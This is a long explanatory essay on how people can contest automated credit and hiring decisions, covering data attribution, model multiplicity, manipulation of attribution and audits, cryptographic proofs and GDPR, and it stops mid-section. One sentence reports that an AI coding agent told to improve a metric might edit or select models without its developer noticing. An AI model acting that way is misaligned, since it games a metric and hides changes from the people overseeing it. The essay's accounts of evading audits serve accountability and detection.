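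### When a language model makes the decision

Suppose an employer has a large language model score job applications out of 10 and rejects every applicant who scores below 6. The score depends on the prompt, which contains the employer's instructions and the application, and on two kinds of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text. In fine-tuning, the developer or a later supplier trains it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps a few thousand past hiring decisions.

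The employer can test the prompt without using any training data. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information from a prompt, runs the model several times without it, and counts the information as influential if the answers change. If a rejected applicant's score rises when the employer removes a line about preferring "recent graduates", she has strong reason to suspect that the line hurt her. The test doesn't show how the model came to treat the line as it did.

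Fine-tuning data are the easiest training data to trace. There may be only a few thousand records, every run starts from the same pretrained model, and retraining is often feasible. All of MAGIC's near-perfect results for language models are for fine-tuning data. But this kind of trace doesn't cover the data used in pretraining. If the model learned during pretraining to give applicants with certain names lower scores, no list of fine-tuning records will reveal that.

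Tracing outputs to pretraining data is much harder. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three influence methods on small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained each model twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, and checked whether the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence contained the pattern or fact.

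For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training sentences contained the same pattern. For the use of words like "himself", the figure was 30% with the best method. For facts, it was at most 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names.

Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove these sentences and retrain the model, so the sentences may have influenced it. Many of the sentences without the grammatical pattern were still related to it. But a rejected applicant could do little with a list of sentences that mention her university and have nothing to do with hiring. According to the same paper, an earlier study of larger models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, found the documents that supported a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30%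 to 55% of cases.

Few people can check such traces by retraining the model. Nautiyal obtained a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.64 on a small language model, but lacked the resources for the hundreds of retrainings needed to test models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. On a model with 160 million parameters, none of the methods he tried gave results distinguishable from noise.

Text matching is a simpler approach. OLMoTrace searches the training text of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models for word-for-word matches with passages in a model's answer. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. The search would also miss a paraphrase that had more influence on the answer. If the model gives only a score, such as 4 out of 10, the tool has almost nothing to search for. If the model adds a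 written reason, such as "lacks leadership experience", the tool might find thousands of pages with the same stock phrase, and possibly none of them affected the score.

Matching words can still beat influence estimates at finding relevant text. In one of the grammatical tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, all of the top ten sentences found by BM25, an ordinary text-search formula, had the right pattern, compared with 30% for the best influence method. BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three patterns. These tests measure relevance, and a relevant document may have made no difference to the answer.

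The employer usually has no pretraining data to search. It typically sends applications to a model hosted by the developer or a supplier and gets back text. Even if it runs a downloaded model itself, it usually has only the parameters, because many developers release those but keep the training data private. The employer may hold the fine-tuning data if it supplied its own past hiring decisions. Otherwise, a rejected applicant would have to ask another organisation for the training records.

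### Tracing a decision to a stage of development

Deng and colleagues list methods that attribute behaviour to single tokens, groups of records or whole collections of text, rather than to individual records. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute it to stages of development, such as pretraining or a round of fine-tuning. They ask how the model would have behaved if the updates from one stage had not happened but the other stages had.

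They estimate this without retraining. For each step in the stage, they estimate how later steps carried forward the change it made to the parameters, then work out that change's effect on the behaviour. They then add up the effects of all the steps. Unlike most attribution methods, this one accounts for practical details of training, such as momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and changes in the step size.

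Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification and toxic text detection, and used it to identify stages in which a model had learned misleading associations. Leaving out a whole stage is a much bigger change than leaving out one record, so a straight-line estimate can be further off. The calculation also needs a detailed record of the training run, which only the developer is likely to have.

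The effect of the last training stage doesn't have to be estimated, because undoing that stage gives the model as it was before the stage began. If a supplier fine-tuned a model on an employer's past decisions, the supplier can give the rejected applicant's file to the earlier version with the same prompt. Suppose the earlier version scores her 7 and the fine-tuned one scores her 4, consistently over repeated runs. She then knows that fine-tuning lowered her score and whose data to ask about, but she still doesn't know whether any of those data were faulty.

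### Which traces could bear weight in a dispute

For linear regression and regularised logistic regression, a trace could be strong evidence. The estimates are accurate for most single records, and retraining the model to check them takes so little computation that neither side needs to rely on the estimates. Models made of decision trees usually train quickly too, so the parties can skip the estimate and retrain, with several random seeds if training involves chance.

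If an organisation can afford to retrain a neural network many times, an influence ranking is a reasonable way to choose which records to check. The ranking is not evidence that those records changed the decision. To get that evidence, the organisation needs to retrain the network with and without the records over many random seeds, because a single retraining proves little.

For a larger network, or a language model's fine-tuning data, a MAGIC trace could count as evidence on its own if the developer used a smooth training procedure, can repeat the run exactly and reports it honestly, and if the group of records is a small share of the data. It would be evidence about that model, not about what another seed would have produced. If these conditions aren't met, the trace is only a reason to investigate further.

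No current method can trace a large language model's decision to individual pretraining records accurately enough to settle a dispute. Text matches can prove only that a document was in the data. A person rejected by such a model would do better to test the prompt and, if the supplier has kept the earlier version, compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

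## Can the organisation steer the result?

The accuracy tests described so far assume that whoever runs the method wants the right answer. In a dispute, the bank would usually prefer a trace that finds nothing embarrassing. It also holds the model, the data and the code, so the applicant sees only what the bank hands over.

An organisation that invented attribution scores to mislead her would risk being caught. In a logistic regression, one formula gives the influence of every record on every test case, so the true scores fit together in a pattern that invented numbers would usually break. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, show that an auditor who can submit test cases could detect invented scores without seeing the training data, using a number of test cases roughly proportional to the number of features. A dishonest organisation would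 do better to tamper with the model and then calculate the scores correctly.

### Steering the scores through the model

Yadav and colleagues tested that kind of tampering. In their set-up, the training data and test cases are fixed, and the influence scores are calculated honestly. But whoever trains the model secretly steers it towards the scores they want, while keeping it about as accurate as an honestly trained model.

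The models were logistic regressions that classified photographs using features from an existing neural network. For each of three photo collections, the researchers picked 50 training images at random and tried to move each one to the top of the influence ranking. They succeeded for 64%, 74% and 88% of the images when accuracy could fall by at most three percentage points, and for 85% to 94% when there was no limit.

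A bank would more likely want to hide a record than promote one, and to hide it in the trace of a single refusal. The experiments instead promoted records in a ranking by influence on a whole test set. Still, promoting harmless records pushes the others down the list. But the control is incomplete, as Yadav and colleagues also prove that some records can't be moved to the top by any choice of parameters.

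A second experiment concerned developers who use influence scores to reweight training data and so make a later model fairer. Tampering with the first model changed none of its decisions, so checking those decisions would not have revealed the tampering, but it changed the later model's gap between groups by as much as 16%.

Simple models have a good defence against steering. The influence formula assumes that training reached the lowest point of the loss, and a steered model generally isn't at that point. An auditor with the data and the parameters can check this, as Yadav and colleagues suggest. Retraining a regularised logistic regression would also expose the tampering, because its loss has only one lowest point. Neural networks have many low points, so passing the same check is weaker evidence that the model wasn't steered.

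An honest organisation can also end up with a distorted trace if others took part in the training. Several banks might train a fraud model together, each keeping its own records and sending only model updates to a central server. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, simulated this kind of training with ten participants and image data. The participant with the lowest measured contribution added synthetic data to its own training to raise that measure, and moved from tenth place to between second and seventh, depending on the images and the network. Accuracy mostly held up, though it fell by about four percentage points in the worst case. A standard filter for suspicious updates caught the cheating participant in at most 2% of rounds, compared with the 10% expected from picking a participant at random.

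The scores in that study are a reason to be cautious about any ranking of who contributed what. But they measured each participant's contribution to overall accuracy, so they don't show that a participant could hide its part in one refusal.

### Editing a model or choosing one

An organisation that can steer the decision itself has less need to steer the scores. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, start from predictive multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models that disagree about particular individuals. Such disagreement is often innocent, but a party with a stake in the outcome can exploit it in two ways:

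- *Hard manipulation*: train a model normally, then edit its parameters until it gives a chosen person the desired decision.
- *Soft manipulation*: train many models, each of them defensible, and keep one that gives the desired decision.

Either way, the model has to stay about as accurate as the one an honest analyst would have picked, which Chou and colleagues call the reference model. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In most of their tests, the score could be at most 1% worse than the reference model's.

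The five-borrower model has only one weight, so raising the applicant's score also changes every borrower's score. Larger models can allow an organisation to change one person's score alone. Chou and colleagues edited models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, where each person's score is a sum of numbers attached to the groups they fall into. With enough groups, changes to those numbers can cancel out for everybody except the target. They prove that this works for any person in the scored data if the model has roughly at least as many adjustable numbers as there are distinct people. The same proof covers the last layer of a neural network.

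They tested this on four standard data sets covering home-equity credit, reoffending, income and German credit. The validation sets, which developers use to compare models, contained 13,023 people in total. For all but one of them, an edit could reverse the decision while keeping the Brier score within the 1% limit. Each reversal was a separate edit for one person, so this doesn't mean a bank could reverse everyone's decision at once. The score barely moves because one person is a tiny part of the average. A real applicant wouldn't be in the validation set, so reversing her decision need not change the reported score. However, the edited models were very large. The one for German credit had 19,061 adjustable numbers for 800 people.

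Soft manipulation can reverse the decision for fewer people. For each data set, Chou and colleagues trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models of six types, varying the settings, the data cleaning and the random seeds. They counted the people in a separate test set for whom at least one sufficiently accurate model reversed the reference model's decision.

| Data | People tested | Reversible, Brier score within 1% | Reversible within 1%, with further checks | Reversible, Brier score within 5% |
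|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Reoffending | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Income | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The further checks covered how well the model ranked people, whether its probabilities matched the observed rates and, where the data allowed, whether it favoured one group over another. Without these checks, only 26 candidate models for German credit were within the 1% limit, but choosing among them could reverse nearly half of the decisions. With the checks, a third of the German applicants could still have got the opposite answer.

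Any of this can happen without anyone intending it. Chou and colleagues point out that an AI coding agent told to improve a metric might edit or select models without its developer noticing.

An organisation can also steer statistics built from many predictions, which matters when a complaint concerns a pattern rather than one person's case. In a study of California wildfires, the reference model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth to climate change. Other models within the 1% limit gave figures from −11% to 48%. The further checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%, which is still wide for anyone arguing about damages.

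Chou and colleagues also tested a proposed remedy, the Reconcile algorithm, which finds cases where two models disagree and corrects the models using real outcomes. They paired the reference model with whichever model most confidently reversed a given person's decision. After the corrections, both models gave the reversed decision for 6.5% of people in the home-equity data and 41.9% in the German data. With a randomly chosen partner, the figures were 1.1% and 19.9%, partly because many random partners already agreed with the reference model.

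### What an auditor can detect

Chou and colleagues set out what an auditor could detect with increasing levels of access. Each row below adds to the access in the row above.

| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | Selective choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and the model's outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Ability to submit test cases | Not detected | Not detected |
| Training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
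| A model search registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

The table comes from reasoning, not from trials with real auditors. It assumes that organisations avoid outright lies for fear of penalties, but they can still be vague, for example by describing an edit as "post-processing".

Test cases don't reveal whether the bank edited or selected the model, because either kind of model gives consistent results on them. An auditor who has the training data and code can detect editing by retraining the model and finding that the parameters don't match. Retraining a selected model reproduces it, because the bank did train it that way. To detect selection, the auditor also needs to know which other models the bank tried, and the disclosed code may not include them.

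Even if the organisation is honest, its model may not match perfectly. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) note in *ZKBoost* that ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware or software. An auditor then has to judge whether a small mismatch is innocent, which is hardest when the applicant is very close to the threshold.

Registering a search in advance means recording, before any training, which models the organisation will try, on which data, and how it will choose between them. Drug trials already work this way. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and found no setting where registering a model search was required. They think registration suits a one-off analysis, such as an expert's report for a court, better than a lending model that the bank keeps revising.

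The timing of the model choice offers some protection even without registration. If the bank chose its model before the applicant applied, it can't have done so to refuse her in particular, though it may have picked one that refuses people like her. The risk is greater once the bank knows who is complaining, for instance if it trains a new model for the review.

### A correct trace of a selected model

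Suppose the bank trains 200 models of about equal accuracy. Of these, 150 would approve the applicant and 50 would refuse her, and the bank keeps one of the 50. An expert traces the refusal to 40 past loans, and retraining the model without them changes the decision. The bank checks the 40 files and finds no errors.

Every step of that trace is correct, but the trace doesn't show that three quarters of the bank's own models would have approved her with all 40 loans still in the data. It explains why the selected model refused her but not why the bank selected that model, which is what she most needs to know.

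The bank might even choose, from the 50 models that refuse her, the one whose most influential records look soundest. Chou and colleagues didn't test this, but it seems plausible, because Yadav and colleagues suspect that the reason influence scores can be steered is that similar models can have different influential records. Someone contesting a decision should therefore ask not only for a trace but also how many models the organisation trained and what the others would have decided.

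### Records kept for each decision

Many of these problems are easier to handle if the bank keeps good records from the start. For each decision, it would need to store the applicant's features as the model received them, the score, the threshold and the model version. For each version, it would need to store the training data as they stood at the time, the code and settings, the random seeds, and details of the software and hardware. None of this is difficult for a credit model trained on 20,000 loans.

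For larger models, Nautiyal's logging tool also links each record's stored gradient to the file the record came from, so an investigator can go directly from an influential record to its source. The tool slowed training by 11.3% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

The data behind a decision often come from outside the organisation. An employer may report the wrong salary to a credit agency, the agency may sell the bank a score based on it, and another lender may later take the bank's refusal into account. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording the whole chain, from the inputs to a decision through to its later effects. At present, people usually lose track of data that pass from one organisation to another. A record of the chain would help the applicant find out where the wrong salary came from and which organisation is responsible for it. The proposal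 was a concept rather than a working system, and Singh and colleagues accept that technology alone won't solve accountability.

The bank writes its own records and could change them later. A cryptographic commitment makes this much harder. The bank computes a short code from a file, such as the finished model, and publishes the code or deposits it with a third party. The code reveals nothing about the file, and the bank can't feasibly produce a different file that matches it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that commitments can stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then using another. With each decision, the customer can get a proof that the committed model made it.

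### Proofs that keep the data secret

A commitment to a model doesn't show how the organisation made the model. A proof of training is evidence that a particular model came from particular data by a stated procedure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on "proof of learning", which set out what evidence a training run should produce.

A bank that doesn't want to show anyone its model or data could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Melissaris and colleagues built one for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. For a data set of about 30,000 credit-card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower one, and the two sides exchanged 61 gigabytes of data. The bank would have to train with a modified form of arithmetic, which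 changed accuracy by no more than 1%. The proof convinces only the party that takes part in the exchange, so an applicant couldn't simply forward it to a court.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which the provider first proves that a hidden model was trained on hidden data. Auditors can later request further calculations on both, which could in principle include an influence calculation for a disputed refusal.

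Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, regard zero-knowledge proofs as usually too slow for large neural networks. They cite a system that needs up to a second per training step for only 10 million parameters. They propose instead a signed log that the trainer can add to but not rewrite. At every step, software records compact fingerprints of the parameters and the data, and it repeats a random sample of steps to catch false entries. A checker can then tell whether the training used a particular record. Training a model with 2 billion parameters this way took at most 19% longer. The fast version relies on a disguised program running on the organisation's own machines, and assumes that the organisation can't alter or imitate it.

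Neither approach shows that the provider chose its training data honestly. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can engineer its training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit but performs badly in use. One such model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and under 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't reveal the problem. Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable. The remedy is to make the provider commit to its model and then test it on fresh, independent data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which certifies properties of finished language models without rerunning their training, also warns about test data known in advance.

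A proof of training can't show whether the bank chose its model selectively either, since the bank did train that model as stated. Keeping the loan files secret also makes the applicant's main argument harder to support. A proof might confirm that 40 hidden loans decided her refusal, but somebody still has to read the files to find out whether any are mislabelled.

### Rerunning the training independently

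If a credit model trains in seconds, an independent expert with confidential access to the data and code could check it without most of the cryptography. The expert can retrain the model, compare it with the one the bank used, and retrain again without the disputed loans. The expert can also train a few hundred other reasonable models and count how many refuse the applicant. If only 5% do, the bank should have to explain its choice, though this doesn't prove that it selected its model to refuse her, because an honest bank may also have ended up with an unusual one.

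When training takes too long for this, the organisation can do most of the work while the expert makes spot checks. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, designed such a procedure:

1. The checker sends the organisation a list of random subsets of the training data, each with a random seed.
2. The organisation trains a model on each subset and returns the models with its attribution scores.
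3. The checker retrains a few of these models, chosen in secret, and stops if any don't match.
4. The checker uses the returned models to test whether the scores predict the effects of changing the data almost as well as the best possible scores would.

The last step has to compare the scores with the best possible ones, because the predictions might still look acceptable on their own if an organisation halved every score or slightly favoured some records.

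The number of models the checker must retrain depends on the precision required, not on the size of the data set. But the guarantee covers all the scores together and is weak for any one record. If each subset contains half of the records, a tolerance of 0.0001 in the average squared error would let the bank misstate one loan's effect on the applicant's probability by 0.02, when she was only 0.03 short of approval. Reducing the possible misstatement to 0.002 would take about 10,000 times as many retrainings. For a single dispute, retraining without the disputed loans is a better use of the effort.

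The procedure also requires both sides to agree beforehand on the data, the type of model and the training method, so it can verify a trace but not the choice of model behind it.

### When the bank has replaced the model

Lenders update their models, so the one that refused the applicant may no longer be in use when someone reviews her complaint. If the bank kept that version with its data, code and seeds, an expert can still do everything described above, and an earlier commitment would show that it is the right version. If the bank kept only the finished model, the expert can confirm that it refuses her but can't trace the refusal to any records. If the bank kept nothing, the expert can only build a substitute, which might be just as accurate and still decide her case differently.

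Running her application through the new model doesn't settle whether the old refusal was justified. If the new model approves her, she may get her loan, but newer data or a different random seed could explain the change. If it refuses her, that doesn't justify the old refusal either, and a bank that trained the new model after she complained could have chosen it because it refuses her.

Chou and colleagues therefore recommend that firms keep dated versions and assess a contested decision using the version that made it. This is straightforward for a bank with its own credit model. An employer that uses a language model hosted by another company may have no copy to keep, and would need a contract requiring the developer to preserve the version the employer used.

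## Does a changed prediction show that the decision was wrong?

Suppose the bank has kept everything and discloses all of it. It retrains the model without 40 of the 20,000 loans, and the refused applicant's estimated probability of repayment rises from 0.77 to 0.81, just above the threshold. The trace is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the bank should lend to her.

### The missing premise

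Her argument might go like this:

1. The model trained on all 20,000 loans refused her.
2. The same model trained without 40 of those loans would have approved her.
3. Therefore the bank should reverse the refusal.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a reason why the 40 loans should not have counted. Almost any decision would change if enough of the data changed. In the mortgage data that Meyer and colleagues studied, changing the right 6% of the labels could reverse any prediction.

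Yang and colleagues' proposal includes the missing step, a reason for excluding the records. That reason must be independent of the result. Arguing that the loans should be removed because they led to the applicant's denial would be circular. One test is whether she could give the same reason if the loans had helped her. A clerk's error, for example, passes this test because it would still be an error if it had raised her score.

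A fault that justifies leaving out one record therefore justifies leaving out every record that has it. In the five-borrower example, removing D alone reverses the refusal. But if the bank bought D's record from a lender that had no right to sell it, and B's and C's records came from the same lender, all three should be left out. The applicant's score is then −0.2, a firmer refusal than the original −0.037.

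She therefore needs to show that some of the records have a disqualifying fault, and that correcting this fault throughout the data changes her result. This would show that she would have received the loan under the bank's own rule, applied to sound data. It wouldn't show that she would have repaid, but she usually doesn't need to show that.

### Reasons for leaving a record out

A wrong label is the clearest reason, and the original loan file can prove the error. If the model approves her after the bank corrects every label it knows is wrong, the bank should reverse the refusal. Sending her case to a loan officer instead would let the bank refuse her again on new grounds.

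It is harder to argue that the past borrowers were relevantly different from her. Everyone differs from her in some way, so she has to show that the difference affects repayment and that the model couldn't take it into account. For example, 25 of the 40 borrowers might have defaulted after a local factory closed, while she works in a hospital. The bank could retrain the model without any of the loans affected by the closure and check whether it predicts repayment more accurately on recent loans to people like her. If it doesn't, the difference probably matters little.

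How much weight to give the closure is a matter of judgement, so the remedy is a fresh decision by a person who knows about the closure. The remedy for the essay about the cyclist is simpler, because a teacher can read it again without having to settle whether an essay about a memoir was relevant to its grade.

A record can also be accurate but unlawful for the bank to use, for instance if the borrower supplied it only for another purpose. The relevant evidence is where the record came from and what permission came with it. An unlawful record may well have made the model more accurate, so a changed prediction doesn't suggest that the model was mistaken about her. The bank has wronged the past borrowers more directly than it has wronged her. It should retrain without all such records and decide her case again with the new model, which, as with B, C and D, may still refuse her.

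Past discrimination is the most difficult reason to apply. Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, propose finding and removing the training records that reflect biased past decisions. But deleting the records of women whom loan officers wrongly refused also leaves the model with fewer records of women to learn from. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) examines more broadly how a model's unfairness would differ if people had collected or labelled its training records differently.

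The data rarely has a single correct version to go back to. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, an employer's model proposes a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If discrimination may have lowered each woman's salary in the training data by up to $10,000, the proposal could have been anything from $68,000 to $83,000.

For a loan, the bank could calculate the applicant's result under every plausible correction:

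- If all of them approve her, the bank should reverse the refusal.
- If all of them refuse her, correcting the discrimination would not have got her the loan.
- If the results are mixed, the data can't settle her case and a person should decide it.

The bank should retrain the model in any case, because the same labels affect other applicants.

### Close decisions and convenient sets

A close decision tends to have a small removal set, however good the data are. If each of the most influential loans moves the estimate by about 0.001, an applicant at 0.79 needs about ten removals, while one at 0.50 needs at least 300. Broderick and colleagues found the same fragility in large, clean data sets, so a small removal set is not evidence of bad data. But if there are bad data, they are more likely to have decided a close case than a clear one, so checking the labels is most worthwhile in close cases.

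If sensitivity to the training data were enough to reverse a refusal, it would also be enough to reverse an acceptance. The bank could search for a convenient set of loans whose removal from the training data would undo an acceptance. An applicant who scored 0.83 might fall below the threshold if the bank removed 40 well-chosen loans that borrowers had repaid, but that would not be a good reason to refuse her.

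The bank can avoid both problems by setting the rule for excluding records in advance and having someone check the files without knowing which way each loan pushes the applicant's score. This leaves one corrected data set, which gives one answer if the model is trained without randomness.

### A baseline from accepted applicants

Suppose the check finds six wrong labels among the 40 loans in her removal set. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because mislabelled records tend to rank high in influence-based searches. Even a sound refusal may have a removal set with a higher error rate than the training data as a whole.

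One possible baseline is the removal sets of similar people whom the bank accepted. An expert could pick 50 accepted applicants whose files resemble hers and whose estimates were about as far above the threshold as hers was below it, at around 0.83. For each of them, the expert would run the same search for loans whose removal would have turned the acceptance into a refusal. A reviewer would then check the labels in all 51 sets, hers and the other 50, without knowing which applicant each set belonged to.

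If the typical set has five wrong labels, her refusal depended on records about as reliable as those behind other people's acceptances. If the typical set has one, the records that counted against her are unusually unreliable, and the bank should check its labels more widely. Comparing her set only with those of other refused applicants could hide the problem, because if clerks often entered late payments as defaults, every refused applicant's set might contain such errors and hers would look normal.

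With 40 loans in each set, there could be up to 2,040 files to check. Overlap between the sets would reduce that number, and ten comparisons might be enough for a first look. The overlap also means that the comparisons are not independent, so a small difference would be weak evidence.

The statistical test by Konrad and Kuschnig uses similar logic. It divides the rest of the data into blocks, finds the most influential set in each, and uses these sets to estimate how large the biggest effect would be from ordinary sampling variation. The test must compare the most influential set with other most influential sets, because a set picked for its influence always looks extreme beside a typical one. The comparison with accepted applicants would also cover the quality of the records, but it is an untested suggestion.

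### Effects on other applicants

Removing records can change the model's decisions about other people. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021), Black and Fredrikson trained small neural networks on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. In one case, removing one man's record changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the data set. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that choosing among equally good models usually sets similar people's interests against each other.

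This is a good reason not to adopt a retrained model just because one applicant does better under it. But the bank can use the retrained model as evidence about her case, approve her, and leave the existing model in place for everyone else. If the records are faulty, it should correct them for all future applicants. The bank will then refuse some applicants whom the old model would have accepted, but they have no strong claim to benefit from an error. People who already have loans are in a different position, because they have made plans that depend on those loans.

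### When a decision depends on a stranger's record

Even if all 40 loans turn out to be sound, the applicant could object that her loan shouldn't depend on so few other people. Black and Fredrikson make this argument about single records. They imagine someone in reasonable financial health whose car loan depends on whether an unrelated person once applied to the same bank and so ended up in the training data. In their view, such a decision may be unfair because it depends on chance rather than justified criteria.

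They define a person's leave-one-out unfairness as the largest change in the probability of any outcome that removing one training record can cause:

LUF(x) = max |P(x gets outcome k, training on S) − P(x gets outcome k, training on S without record i)|

Here x is the person, S is the training data, and the maximum is over all records i and all outcomes k. The probabilities are over the randomness in training. If training is not random, each probability is 0 or 1, so the measure is 1 if there is a single record whose removal would change the person's outcome, and 0 otherwise.

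The man in the census example was 39, had an 11th-grade education and worked in a service job. One of the predictions that changed was for a self-employed woman of 51 with a bachelor's degree, whose file has no apparent connection to his. The network predicted with 0.87 confidence that she earned more than $50,000 when his record was in the data, and predicted the opposite when it was not.

Black and Fredrikson removed 100 records one at a time, keeping the random seed fixed. At least one of these removals changed the prediction for about 7% of people in the German credit data and 10% in the census data. The true shares are probably higher, because they tried only a sample of the records. Linear models were much less sensitive. On both data sets, removals changed their predictions only for people whose estimates were within ten percentage points of the 50% cut-off. For a simple credit model,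 this complaint mostly concerns close cases, but removing one record can change even a confident prediction by a neural network.

### How often retraining changes a decision

Besides the choice of records, the random seed or the design of the model can also cause predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* examined predictions of reoffending and found that real data can allow competing models with "wildly conflicting predictions". Meyer and colleagues extend the idea to dataset multiplicity. They consider all the data sets that an organisation might plausibly have had if its data had no errors or gaps, and ask whether models trained on each would give a person the same prediction.

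Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measure the disagreement with a flip rate. They retrain a model 100 times and calculate the share of model pairs that disagree about a person. If 70 models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her, 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so her flip rate is about 42%.

They applied this to simulated data and to predictions of death within 30 days of a heart attack. Logistic regression and neural networks were often about equally accurate overall, but the networks' estimates for individuals varied much more. For large networks, changing only the random seed moved individual estimates about as much as drawing a new sample of training data.

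Disagreement can be much rarer. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Using records of past releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, even though the models often weighted the features quite differently. Under their formula, agreement could be as low as 57% if each model were wrong about 30% of people. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold.

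All 78 models gave the same answer for nearly 70% of people. For the remaining roughly 30%, at least one model gave a different answer, although two random models gave different answers only 9% of the time. Chou and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of people for whom at least one model's answer differs from a reference model's. Being in that group is a weak basis for a complaint, because one different answer out of 78 is enough to put someone in it. The complaint would be much stronger if most equally good models would have approved the person.

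### Is an arbitrary decision wrong in itself?

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, raise the problem of how to justify a decision to someone whom an equally accurate model would have treated better. A bank can't defend its model as the more accurate one, so it can only say that it had to pick some model, which has nothing to do with the person it decided about. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) argues that when an equally justifiable model would have preserved people's rights, the choice of model raises questions of moral and legal responsibility. The paper also found that the risk of arbitrary treatment was not shared fairly, because it depended on which group a post was about.

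Meyer and colleagues, however, report the view of the philosophers Creel and Hellman that arbitrary models are not necessarily a concern. The problem arises when many organisations rely on the same arbitrary model, so that all of them refuse the same person. If a loan applicant can go to five other lenders with different models, one unlucky refusal does her little harm. Any threshold also separates people who are almost identical, and a loan officer might have decided differently on another day. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes arbitrariness as a more significant concern in fields such as law and medicine, where a person typically faces a single high-stakes decision with no equivalent alternative.

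If refusing the applicant was arbitrary, approving her might have been just as arbitrary. Arbitrariness alone therefore supports a better procedure, such as a fresh human decision or an average over many models, but not an automatic loan. Correcting a wrong label, by contrast, favours one particular answer.

Singh and Castillo argue for giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, by analogy with the principle that doubt should benefit the defendant. Among people released in 2019, this method wrongly classed 27.8% of those who did not reoffend as likely to reoffend, compared with an average of 43.0% for single models trained without the search for more equal error rates. But it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with an average of 17.0% for those single models.

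Their argument depends on the decision being punitive, so that the person is harmed when the model overestimates the risk. Wrongly refusing a borrower harms her too, but a loan she can't repay may also harm her, and the bank has a limited amount to lend. Meyer and colleagues note that giving everyone their most favourable result is often impossible when resources are limited. If she was narrowly refused and no faulty records contributed to the decision, a new review by a loan officer is probably the most she can reasonably ask for.

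## What does the law let a contestant obtain?

Nearly every check described so far requires the bank's loan records, its training code and the finished model. The refused applicant has none of them, and neither EU law nor US federal law gives her a general right to inspect other borrowers' records. In the EU, she can demand an explanation of the decision, and a court or regulator can examine material that she may not be allowed to see. In the US, she can demand the reasons for a credit refusal, but she usually has to sue to get much more.

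### The right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

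Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency. Applicants could once be left without an explanation, because the agency could say that the lender had made the decision, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, the court held that calculating the score already counts as an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. The applicant can therefore ask the agency itself for an explanation.

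Article 22 still doesn't apply if a human genuinely reviews the case. The reviewer must have the training and authority to depart from the score, so a clerk who only passes on the result doesn't count. Stewart notes that the SCHUFA judges did not address whether people may test the system that scored them.

### A refused phone contract

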